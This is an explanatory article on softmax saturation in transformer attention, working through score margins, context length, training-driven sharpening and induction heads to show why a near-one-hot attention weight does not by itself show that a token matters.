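# Softmax saturation and what a near-one-hot attention distribution says about a token's importance

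## What an attention weight measures, and three meanings of importance

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models, uses attention to move information from one part of a text to another. For each position in the text, attention distributes a total weight of 1 over the positions that position can draw on. The weight is often spread widely, but sometimes almost all of it falls on a single position. The distribution is then near-one-hot (a one-hot list has a single 1 and otherwise zeros). The softmax, the function that produces the weights, is then saturated or close to it, which means that small changes in its inputs barely change its outputs.

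People who study language models often plot these weights, and they can easily take a weight near 1 as a sign that the word matters. That inference is sometimes right, depending on how the weight came about, what the position adds at that weight, and what "matter" means.

### From tokens to weights

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the running vector at each position, which is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position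 separately.

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices and adds its own output to the residual stream. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, which had eight heads in each attention part.

To update position *i*, a head multiplies the vector at *i* by one matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vector at each source position, meaning each position that *i* can draw on, by two other matrices to get a key and a value. In models that generate text from left to right, the source positions are *i* and everything before it. The query and the keys determine how much weight each source position gets, and the head uses those weights to combine the values into an update for *i*.

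The attention score of source position *j* is the dot product of the query and the key, divided by the square root of their length:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The dot product is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The division keeps scores from growing simply because the vectors have more entries. The softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives the attention weights:

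$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_n e^{s_{in}}}$$

Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights for one query position sum to 1. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation, for all positions at once and with the values included, as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The weights of one query position in one head form a row. The source position with the largest weight is the row's peak. Here is a row with four source positions, whose scores are 8, 2, 1 and 0:

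| Source position | Attention score | *e* to the score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2,980.96 | 0.9963 |
| B | 2 | 7.39 | 0.0025 |
| C | 1 | 2.72 | 0.0009 |
| D | 0 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |

The third column sums to about 2,992, and each weight is that column's entry divided by the sum. A has the largest weight, about 400 times B's, although its score is only 6 higher.

This arithmetic gives the same four weights whether A is the marker that many models place at the start of a text, the word just before the query position, or a noun central to the whole passage.

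### From weights to output

Once a head has its weights, it multiplies each value vector by the weight of its position and adds up the results. One more learned matrix then converts the sum to the size of the residual stream. Because these steps are linear, the order does not matter, and one can just as well apply the last matrix to each value first. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, call the result a projected value vector. It is the vector that a source position would add to the residual stream if its weight were 1. With $\tilde v_j$ for the projected value vector of position *j*, the head's output at position *i* is

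$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\tilde v_j$$

and in the row above it is $0.9963\,\tilde v_A + 0.0025\,\tilde v_B + 0.0009\,\tilde v_C + 0.0003\,\tilde v_D$. The attention part of the layer adds the sum of all its heads' outputs to the residual stream.

An attention weight is a multiplier that sets what fraction of a source position's projected value vector goes into the sum. The vector itself can have any length and direction. Elhage and colleagues make this separation explicit. One pair of matrices (for queries and keys) determines which positions a head moves information from, and another pair (for values and outputs) determines what it moves and how it writes it. Only the first pair is used to compute the weights, so the weights alone don't show what the head moves or how it writes it.

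### What an attention map shows

An attention map shows one head's rows of attention weights for one text. It is usually a grid, with a row for each query position, a column for each source position and darker cells for larger weights. Another form draws lines between two copies of the sentence, with darker lines for larger weights. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) used the second form in *What Does BERT Look At?* to survey BERT, an early transformer trained largely to fill in hidden words. The version they studied has 144 heads, so a single sentence yields 144 maps, and a striking cell in one map describes only one of those heads.

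On such a map, the row from the worked example appears as one nearly black cell and three almost invisible ones. Readers are inclined to conclude that the dark cell's word matters, partly because the columns are labeled with words, so the cell looks like a link between words, and partly because darkness is the only quantity shown. Researchers' own language also encourages this conclusion. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that attention "could yield more interpretable models", while Clark and colleagues describe weights as governing how "important" every other token is when the head computes the next representation of the current one. The latter description applies only to one step of one head, but people tend to forget that limit when they look at a map.

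The token labels on an attention map can also mislead. A column labelled "dog" stands for the position where "dog" entered the model, but by the middle layers the vector there has taken in information from many other positions. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) traced the residual stream and found that the similarity between a token's vector and its original embedding had dropped substantially by mid-depth. They also shuffled token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the resulting maps still looked linguistically structured, which is a warning that it takes little for a map to look meaningful. Their results section gives no effect sizes for either finding, so it is hard to know how far the mixing goes.

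In a sharper demonstration, *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) gave models short logic puzzles and replaced the vector at the first full stop of one puzzle with the corresponding vector from another. If the full stop carried the content of its sentence, the model would answer as though it had read the other puzzle's sentence. A DeepSeek model did so in around 60% of cases when the swap was at layer 4, and in about 20% when it was at the layers on either side. In Gemma the swap had negligible effect. A dark cell over a full stop in an attention map may therefore mean that the model is retrieving the sentence's content, at least in some models and layers.

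### Three claims in one reading

"This word matters" can mean that the word's position contributed a lot to the layer's output, that the model's prediction depends on the word, or that the word is important to the meaning of the text. Readers of attention maps tend to assert all three at once, but different evidence supports each claim.

Contribution is how much a source position adds to the output of a head or layer. It depends on the position's attention weight and on the length and direction of its projected value vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that measuring contribution by weights alone ignores the length of the vectors, and that a position with a large weight has hardly any effect on the output if its vector is near zero.

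A near-one-hot row limits this problem within the head. For B to add as much as A in the worked row, its projected value vector would have to be about 400 times as long as A's. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in the BERT head where these lengths varied most, the longest vector was roughly 13 times as long as the shortest. BERT is an old and small model, and the ratio may not carry over to others, but A very probably accounts for most of its head's output. It is much less clear that this output is large enough to matter. If A's vector is close to zero, so is the head's whole output, and other heads determine what the layer adds.

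Causal importance is how much the model's prediction changes when someone alters a token or the attention to it. A large contribution to a head's output does not guarantee causal importance, because later layers may not use that output, may cancel it, or may get the same information by another route. Measuring causal importance takes at least two runs of the model, with and without the alteration. The two kinds of alteration can give different results, because replacing a token changes the input to every head in every layer, while cutting one head's attention to it removes only one route by which the token can affect the prediction. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain predictions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that raw weights are insufficient evidence of causal importance.

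Semantic importance is how much a token matters to the meaning of the text for the task at hand, as a competent reader would judge. It depends on the text and its readers, so it can be assessed without running a model. Attention maps are probably persuasive mostly because a dark cell over a word the reader would have picked anyway feels like confirmation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an interpretation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. The paper argues that conflating the two is dangerous, and that a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case. An attention peak on a semantically important word makes for a plausible interpretation, but does not establish that the interpretation is faithful.

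### A case in which they come apart

GPT-2 small, an early language model, correctly completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* traced how the model handles such sentences head by head, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) summarises its evidence on a group known as Name Mover Heads. These heads attend strongly to "Mary". The more weight they gave the name, the more they pushed the model's output towards it, with a correlation above 0.81. When the researchers checked what the heads copy, the input name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. In these heads, a dark cell over "Mary" in an attention plot does roughly indicate that the name matters to the output.

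The same model has two Negative Name Mover Heads. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes them as having similar properties to the Name Mover Heads but writing in the opposite direction, against the names they attend to. A reader with only the attention maps could not tell which kind of head was pushing towards "Mary" and which was pushing away. The name has the same semantic importance in both cases, but the contributions have opposite signs.

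Measuring causal importance gives a third result. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reports that disabling the three main Name Mover Heads reduced the margin by which the model's output score for "Mary" exceeded its score for "John" by only 5%. Other heads compensated, some with attention patterns much like those of the disabled heads, and the negative heads lowered the score for "Mary" less than before. The experiment shows that closing this route from the name to the prediction changes the prediction little, because the model has other routes. It does not show that the disabled heads were inactive in the intact model, or that the model could produce the answer without "Mary" in the input.

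Conversely, tokens that a reader would call unimportant can affect the result. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to delete only the function words and punctuation marks that could be removed without changing a text's meaning. They then tested four models on the shortened texts, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BABILong, in which the relevant facts are scattered through a long distracting text. Accuracy fell for every model on both tests, by between 1.6 and 6.1 percentage points. Some of that loss may come from feeding the models text unlike their training data, and the experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of losing the tokens themselves.

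Chauhan and colleagues left the text intact and intervened inside the model instead. In one test they set the vectors at full stops and question marks to zero, and in another they set all the other vectors to zero. In five of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, the punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for answering the puzzles. The same was true in one of DeepSeek's twenty-four layers and in none of Gemma's. Causal importance therefore has to be established separately for each model, even though a reader would judge the punctuation equally minor whichever model was solving the puzzles.

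To decide which of the three meanings of importance a near-one-hot row supports, if any, a researcher first has to ask what made the distribution sharp, what the query and key matched on, and whether the peak is an attention sink, a position that draws large weight largely regardless of content. The next questions are the size and direction of what the position adds, and then what the researcher can learn about the head from entropy, a measure of how concentrated a row is. Any claim about the token's effect on the prediction requires intervening on the token or on the attention to it.

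## Finding what made the distribution sharp

A row is near-one-hot when one score is far enough above all the others. The gap required depends on the number of source positions. The gap can come from the query, the keys or the way training shaped the head, and the attention map looks the same in each case.

### Only differences between scores count

Dividing one weight by another cancels the total that both share:

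$$\frac{\alpha_A}{\alpha_B} = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_B}} = e^{s_A - s_B}$$

In the worked row, A's score is 6 points higher than B's, so A's weight is about 400 times B's ($e^6 \approx 403$). Each additional point of difference multiplies this ratio by about 2.7.

Adding the same number to every score changes no weight, because only the differences between scores affect the ratios of the weights. Subtracting 8 from each of the scores 8, 2, 1 and 0 gives 0, -6, -7 and -8, and the softmax produces the same weights for both sets. In the second set, A's score of 0 means that its key is at right angles to the query, and the negative scores of B, C and D mean that their keys point away from the query. A still gets 99.6% of the weight. A peak therefore shows that one key scored higher than the others in its row, but it doesn't show whether that key matched the query well.

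*On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (Lee, 2026) subtracts each row's mean from its scores, which removes the arbitrary baseline. Both sets of scores above then become 5.25, -0.75, -1.75 and -2.75. In one head of LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small open model, the first position in the text scored about 6.1 above the row mean on average, and the query's own position about 1.5 above.

### How large a margin a sharp peak needs

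Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the peak's own exponential gives the peak's weight in terms of gaps:

$$\alpha_{\text{peak}} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j \neq \text{peak}} e^{-(s_{\text{peak}} - s_j)}}$$

Let *m* be the score margin, the peak's score minus the runner-up's. Every other position lies at least *m* below the peak, so each term in the sum is at most $e^{-m}$. With *n* source positions there are *n* - 1 such terms, and therefore

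$$\alpha_{\text{peak}} \geq \frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-m}}$$

For the worked row, with a margin of 6 and four positions, the bound is 99.3%. The actual weight is a little higher because C and D score lower than B. A margin of $\ln(99(n-1))$ guarantees a weight of at least 99%, and this margin grows with the logarithm of the number of positions.

| Source positions | Margin that guarantees 99% | Weight that a margin of 6 guarantees |
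|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.7 | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 28.8% |
| 100,000 | 16.1 | 0.4% |

These are worst cases, in which every other position ties with the runner-up. In real text most positions probably score well below the runner-up, so a smaller margin is often enough. Still, rules of thumb about margins don't carry over from short rows to long ones. *SSA* (Naim, Bhar and colleagues, 2025) derives the same bound and adds that a margin of about 4 brings the largest weight close to 1. That is roughly true for a handful of positions, but a margin of 4 guarantees a largest weight of only 58% for 40 positions and 5% for 1,000.

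In a causal model, *n* also grows with position in the text. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is one-hot whatever the score. The next few rows need only small score margins to look sharp, so a peak there is weak evidence that the head strongly favored one token.

### Length and angle

A dot product is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the score splits into three parts:

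$$s_{ij} = \frac{\lVert q_i\rVert \, \lVert k_j\rVert \cos\theta_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The query's length is the same for every position in a row, so it scales all the gaps between scores together and never changes their order. If the query in the worked example were a quarter as long and pointed the same way, the scores would be 2, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the weights about 65%, 15%, 11% and 9%. The head would still rank the four keys in the same order, with A at the top, but the row would no longer be near-one-hot. Two tokens whose queries point in the same direction can therefore produce rows of very different sharpness.

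Key length and angle both vary across positions, so either can determine which position gets the most weight. Lee measured the variation in key length across 5,888 heads in 16 models with up to 7 billion parameters, dividing the longest key's squared length by the average squared length. The ratio averaged 1.5, which makes the longest key about 22% longer than a typical key. One head in OPT-350m, an older model, reached 26. Randomly initialised models also had ratios near 1.5, so key lengths are already fairly even before training and remain so afterward.

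Small differences in key length can determine the attention weights in a row where all the scores are high, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax's output. The following three sets of scores all produce the worked row.

| Scores of A, B, C, D | One way to get them | Why A has the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 1, 0 | Keys of equal length, at different angles to the query | A's key is closest to the query's direction |
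| 48, 42, 41, 40 | Keys at the same angle to the query, A's 14% longer than B's | A's key is the longest |
| 0, -6, -7, -8 | A's key at right angles to the query, the others pointing away from it | The other keys point away from the query |

In the second case, the query matches the keys of all four words equally well in direction, but A gets nearly all the weight because its key is longer, by an amount well within the usual range.

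Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ corrects for one source of large scores, the number of entries in the query and key. If each has $d_k$ independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$ and a typical size of $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is 8 for 64 entries. A query's dot products with two random keys would then typically differ by about 11, and many attention rows would be close to one-hot before training. Dividing by 8 brings the typical size of a score back to 1. Because the divisor depends only on $d_k$, it doesn't stop training from increasing the norms of queries and keys. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, points out that it also doesn't account for the length of the context.

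### Why long contexts flatten a row

Suppose the text behind the worked row contained another 1,000 positions, each with a score of 1. The query and A's key are unchanged, but the softmax now divides A's exponential by about 5,710 instead of 2,992, and A's weight falls to 52%. With 10,000 extra positions instead of 1,000, it would be about 10%.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that some flattening of this kind is unavoidable. If all scores in a row lie within a spread $\delta$ of each other, then every weight satisfies

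$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta} \leq \alpha_j \leq \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta}$$

If the spread of the scores is fixed, all the weights shrink in proportion to 1/*n* as the row gets longer. The spread in a transformer is limited because the vocabulary is finite, so the input vectors come from a bounded set, and each layer is a continuous function that maps bounded sets to bounded sets. Queries, keys and scores therefore stay within fixed limits however long the text is. In a head that attends to the whole context, every weight must fall below any given threshold once the text is long enough.

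They also trained a one-head model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention weights were concentrated sharply on the right item at that size, but spread out as the number of items kept doubling.

How soon this matters depends on the spread. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the heads of Gemma 7B, an open Google model, had spreads from 0.09 to 32.74, with an average of 5.82. In the smaller Gemma 2B, the average was 5.69 and the maximum 14.78. With a spread of 5.7, close to both averages, the largest weight in a row of 4,000 positions can be at most about 7%. A weight of 99% requires a spread of at least 12.9. A near-one-hot row is therefore more unusual late in a long text than early on, because it requires a head with a much larger spread than average.

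Some models compensate by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the context. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) let a model with 162 million parameters learn a separate multiplier for each context size up to 1,024, and the learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve. He therefore multiplies every score by $s \log n$, where each head learns *s*. This fits the bound above, because the margin that guarantees a given peak weight grows with log *n*, and the multiplier makes the actual margin grow at the same rate. As the context grows, the peak's weight tends to 1 if the unscaled margin exceeds 1/*s*, and to 0 if even the unscaled spread is smaller than 1/*s*. Models trained this way could retrieve a planted fact reasonably accurately from contexts about ten times as long as those in training. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) tested the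 method separately and found that it helped with almost all of the position encodings it tried.

Theorists disagree about whether the logarithm is the right factor. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, derive it in a simplified model, in which weaker scaling makes all tokens collapse towards one direction and stronger scaling makes each token attend only to itself. They see this result as a justification for the scaling in Qwen, a family of language models, and in YaRN, a method for extending a model's context. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) assumes random tokens around a fixed query and derives $n^{2/(d-1)}$ instead, where *d* is the dimension of the token vectors. As the context grows in that model, more tokens fall close to the query's direction, so the highest scores get closer together. *Scale-invariant Attention*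 (2025) proposes a multiplier that grows like the square root of a logarithm.

In models with such a factor, the same query and keys produce a sharper row in the attention map when the context is longer. The relevant scores are the ones that enter the softmax, after any multiplication by the factor.

### Why training sharpens attention

Models usually normalise the vectors that go into a head, which fixes their size. Veličković and colleagues show that a large spread in the head's logits then requires large query and key matrices. Training determines the size of those matrices. It may enlarge them because the task rewards picking out one token, but recent work suggests that sharpness can also develop when the task does not call for it.

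Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, reduce a head to a list of scores and a matrix of values, all free to change, and train it on a yes-or-no decision. Let $u_i$ be how far value *i* points in the direction of the right answer, and $\bar u$ the average of these numbers weighted by attention. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the scores and values change as

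$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} \propto \alpha_i\,(u_i - \bar u), \qquad \frac{du_i}{dt} \propto \alpha_i$$

A position whose value is more helpful than average gains score and weight. With more weight, it also gets larger improvements to its value, which puts it further above average. Varre and colleagues assume that all scores start equal and that no two positions start equally helpful. They prove that the order of helpfulness never changes, the gaps keep growing, and the row converges to a one-hot row. All the weight ends up on the position whose value happened to be slightly more helpful than the others at the start. Many other rows, including evenly spread ones, would also have solved the task.

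The result depends on the type of task and on the softmax. When the model has to match a target vector under squared error, the error shrinks so fast that training effectively stops when the row has sharpened only partway to one-hot. Simulations with a sigmoid, which converts each score to a weight independently of the others, did not show the same polarisation. The model is also very different from a real transformer, where the scores come from queries and keys shared across all texts, so training cannot freely adjust the score of one position in one text. Varre and colleagues note that their proof needs the gradient to keep pointing in one direction, which may not hold in practice, although their experiments suggest that the effect occurs without this condition.

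They also compared two 7-billion-parameter language models, one using softmax attention and the other sigmoid attention, with the same training compute and settings. The softmax model's heads put a markedly larger share of their weight on the highest-scoring token. This supports the claim that softmax contributes to sharpness in real models, but it cannot show that the mechanism in the proof is responsible.

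Their classification experiment is the most relevant to importance. Each input was a sequence of tokens from one of several separate vocabularies, and the model had to name the vocabulary. Any single token identifies the vocabulary, so all tokens are equally informative. Yet a model with one layer and one softmax head became fragile enough that changing one token could reverse its prediction. This fragility gradually disappeared with more heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens. In the one-head model, a token could therefore strongly affect the prediction without being semantically more important than its neighbours.

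An input that makes vectors unusually long can also produce a misleading peak. Naim and colleagues trained small transformers to judge whether every number in a sequence is positive, using numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When a test sequence contained the value 70, attention put virtually all its weight on that value, and the model classified the whole sequence as positive even though some numbers weren't. The model could still classify the individual numbers in such sequences correctly, so the information was available but the head failed to gather it. The embedding turns larger numbers into longer vectors, which spreads the scores further apart. The 70 therefore received nearly all the weight because of its size, although a single negative number elsewhere would have settled the question.

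Naim and colleagues conclude that this is a flaw of the architecture that scale doesn't remove, but their evidence is mixed. Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger language model, handled large numbers after they fine-tuned it, and still failed only on sequences longer than those in training. Ordinary language models also don't represent numbers by vector length in this simple way, though the paper reports that the vectors of ordinary words also differ considerably in length.

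In other settings, sharpness does track relevance. Deora, Ghaderi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Optimization and Generalization of Multi-head Attention*, analyse data in which some tokens carry the label and others are irrelevant. They show that large query and key matrices can saturate the softmax in a way that suppresses the irrelevant tokens, although their training guarantees do not cover matrices that large. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, put a signal in one token per sequence, fill the rest with noise and train the model to recover that token. The heads first align with the signal's average direction and later, in stages, with its finer variations. A high score in such a head is good evidence of relevance, because the whole task is to find the relevant token. This is rarely guaranteed for natural text, so a researcher has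 to check what a given head responds to before treating its peaks as evidence of relevance.

### Score growth in large models and its remedies

In large models, the scores can grow far larger than necessary to make a row sharp. Researchers first noticed this because training can fail when the scores become very large. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced the problem in small models by raising the learning rate, and suggested that it arises because a score is the product of a query and a key, and so grows with the square of the parameters' size. Doubling both the query and key matrices makes every score, and every margin, four times as large. Extremely peaked rows also leave the scores with almost no gradient, and researchers study the collapse in entropy that accompanies unstable training as a problem in its own right.

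The issue has returned with Muon, a newer method for updating a model's matrices during training. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes earlier reports of a "MaxLogit explosion", in which the largest score rises steadily, often almost linearly, and attention becomes too peaked.

One remedy is query-key normalisation, which rescales queries and keys to a standard length before the dot product. The common form makes the average squared entry 1, so each vector has length $\sqrt{d_k}$ and the score becomes $\sqrt{d_k}\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the query and the key. A peak would then reflect only the angles. With 64 entries, the score lies between -8 and 8, and A's score of 8 would require a key pointing in exactly the query's direction. In practice, the normalisation usually includes learned scaling factors, which can make the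 scores large again.

How normalisation is applied also affects how sharp attention becomes. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes training with Muon and normalising all the heads of a layer together. This limited the total size, but a few heads could still grow at the others' expense and developed very concentrated attention. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth.

The other remedy, clipping, checks a head's largest recent score after each training step. If the score exceeds a set limit, clipping shrinks the query and key matrices so that the same input would just meet the limit. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kimi K2, a large language model from 2025, used this method. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) tested limits of 30 and 100 and found that clipping did not prevent instability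 at the highest learning rate it tried. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) tested clipping queries and keys in two training runs that had broken down under low-precision arithmetic. Clipping restored both, with final losses of about 3.7, while a numerical fix inside the softmax left them at 6.45 and 8.07.

Scores remain large in some finished models. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) recorded the largest score of every head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 24 prompts. The maximum was about 4,800, and 26 to 28 heads exceeded 100. The paper identifies these as attention-sink heads and attributes their scores to the query and key biases, which are constants that the model adds to every word's query and key. Fine-tuning with three methods changed the maximum by no more than 1%, so scores of this size don't necessarily keep growing.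 *DriveZero* (2026) studied a vision model for self-driving cars and measured a largest query-key product of 5,125 with normalisation and 995 with clipping at a limit of 1,000.

A score of 4,800 isn't enough to determine the margin, since part of it may be common to all positions. But a margin of 16 is enough to give 99% of the attention to one of 100,000 positions, so a head with scores in the thousands needs only a tiny relative difference between keys to saturate. Rows can still be near one-hot when scores are clipped at 100. These remedies keep training stable, but a model that uses them can still produce every kind of sharp peak described here.

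### Hard and saturated attention in theory

Theorists who study which formal languages transformers can recognise use "saturated" in a different sense. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) defines hard attention as giving all the weight to the position with the highest score, or to the first such position if several tie. Saturated attention divides the weight evenly among all positions that tie for the highest score. Softmax attention approaches saturated attention as the scores are all multiplied by an ever larger number, which happens when a network's parameters keep growing.

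Hard attention and saturated attention both give 1, 0, 0, 0 for the worked row. If B's score were also 8, hard attention would still give 1, 0, 0, 0, but saturated attention would give ½, ½, 0, 0. If all four scores were equal, saturated attention would give each position ¼, which is as far from one-hot as a row can be.

An attention map is saturated when small changes in the scores barely change the weights. The tied row isn't saturated in this sense, because raising B's score by 0.1 moves its weight from 50% to about 52.5%. The same change in the original row lowers A's weight by about 0.03 percentage points.

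The distinction matters in theory because averaging over ties lets a head count. A transformer with saturated attention can decide whether a string contains more ones than zeros, but one with hard attention cannot. Merrill and colleagues cite earlier findings that trained models from before 2021, such as RoBERTa and T5, approximate saturated attention. Those findings are equally compatible with heads that average over many tokens and heads that mostly attend to one, though the everyday meaning of "saturated" might suggest only the latter.

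### What to read beside the map

On a map with an ordinary linear colour scale, the worked row shows one dark cell and three that look empty. The map would look the same if A's score were 48 instead of 8, even though the margin would be 46 instead of 6. But dividing all the scores by 4 would reduce the peak to 65% with a margin of 6, and leave it above 99.99% with a margin of 46.

A researcher who has only the attention weights can recover the margin from their logarithms if the software kept enough decimal places. The natural logarithm of 0.9963/0.0025 is about 6, which is the difference between A's and B's scores. The weights also show which token came second. If A is a word the reader expected, its margin over B can mean something different when B is the start of the text than when B is a synonym of A.

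The attention weights don't determine the absolute scores, because adding the same constant to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged. To get the absolute scores, the researcher has to record them inside the model, after it has applied position information and any length-dependent factor. With those scores and the lengths of the query and of the keys at the peak and the runner-up, the researcher can calculate the angles from the score formula and tell whether A's key was closest to the query's direction or merely longer than the rest. If the query is much longer than others in the same head, scaling it back to their typical length and recomputing the row shows how much of the sharpness came from the query's length.

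## Finding what the query and key matched on

Attention scores and vector lengths can show how A scored so far above B, C and D, but not which properties of the words produced the match. A key may match a query because of the word's meaning, its position, the text before it, or the kind of token it is. Any of these can make an attention row near-one-hot, but they support very different conclusions about the token's importance.

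### One pair of matrices for the weights, another for the output

Since the query and key matrices alone determine a head's weights, Elhage and colleagues multiply them into a single matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. They do the same with the value and output matrices, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. If $x_i$ is the vector that the head reads at position *i*, then, leaving out biases and any separate treatment of position, the attention score and the projected value vector are

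$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \tilde v_j = W_{OV}\,x_j$$

Neither formula contains the other's matrix, so a researcher can change one product without affecting the other.

This makes it easy to construct heads with the same attention map but different outputs. Take two heads in the same layer with the same $W_{QK}$, and suppose for simplicity that every vector has two entries. The first head's $W_{OV}$ leaves vectors unchanged, and the second head's rotates them by 90 degrees. If the vector at A is (1, 0), then in the worked row, A adds (0.9963, 0) to the first head's output and (0, 0.9963) to the second's. Rotating a sum gives the same result as summing the rotated vectors, so the two outputs are at right angles for every row of every text. A third head with the same $W_{QK}$ and a $W_{OV}$ of zeros would output only zeros, although all three heads would have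 identical attention maps on any input.

Real heads can differ in this way. A head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands, so two heads can easily write to parts of it that don't overlap.

The separation also limits what a head can do. The projected value vector of a source position is the same whichever query attends to it. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that attends back to "keep" and helps a one-layer model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When the current word is "in", the head raises the probability of "mind" but must also raise that of "bay". They often found such errors in their small models. A sharp peak on "keep" may therefore be right for the sentence even though part of the head's output is wrong for it.

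### Adjacent positions

Suppose the worked row comes from the text "She visited Aunt Sally", with the query at "Sally". A is "Aunt", B is "Sally", C is "visited" and D is "She". The simplest explanation of the peak on "Aunt" is that the head always attends one position back.

A head can do this without using the words at all. Suppose the model represents position *j* as a point on a circle at the angle $\omega j$, where $\omega$ is a fixed step. If $W_{QK}$ turns the query's own position back by one step, the dot product of query and key is

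$$\cos\big(\omega(i-1-j)\big)$$

which is largest when *j* is *i* - 1. A single circle eventually repeats, so the head needs several with different steps, whose cosines all reach their maximum together only at the previous position. Larger matrices then increase the margin until the row is sharp. Elhage and colleagues describe this rotation as a way for even a one-layer model to attend to a relative position. Many newer models build relative position directly into the score.

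In BERT, Clark and colleagues counted four heads that on average put more than half their weight on the previous token, and five that did the same for the next token. In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) trained a model to translate English into German and found three heads that put a median of 93.5% of their weight on the previous token.

If the head that produced the row in the worked example is of this kind, the weight of 0.9963 is no evidence about the word "Aunt". The row would be just as sharp with "old" in its place. The peak can still matter to the prediction, because the identity of the previous word is useful and some later heads depend on that information.

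### Repeated tokens and the induction head

An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In its basic form, the mechanism requires two heads in different layers.

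1. At the first "Sally", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and adds to the vector at "Sally" the information that "Aunt" came before it.
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head computes a query from the current token.
3. The key at the first "Sally" now carries information about "Aunt", so it matches that query, and the row peaks on "Sally".
4. The head's value and output matrices copy "Sally" and raise its probability as the next token.

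Elhage and colleagues worked this out in a two-layer model and tested it on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though the sequence had no meaning and the usual statistics about which words follow each other didn't help. An induction head's attention can therefore peak on a token that has no semantic importance. The peak is still a good guide to what the head does, because the head raises the probability of the token it attends to.

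The induction head's map shows a line from "Aunt" to "Sally", but it doesn't show that the match is between this "Aunt" and the earlier "Aunt" before "Sally". The other head's map shows only an ordinary peak on the previous word. A researcher who saw only that map could easily dismiss the head as positional and uninteresting, even though the induction head relies on it completely.

The token before the peak can be related to the current one without being an exact copy of it. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing a model's attention heads over many texts. It describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that, on a poem, attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query carried information about an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key carried information about a line break after an "ee" sound. The head copied only the line break. Other heads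 matched words across languages, antonyms, terms for relatives such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. In each case the peak falls one token after the item that matched.

### Grammatical relations

Some heads have peaks that follow grammar. Clark and colleagues treated each BERT head as a parser whose prediction for any word is the other word that receives the most weight. They compared these predictions with the grammatical annotations of *Wall Street Journal* sentences and with a baseline that always picks the word a fixed distance away.

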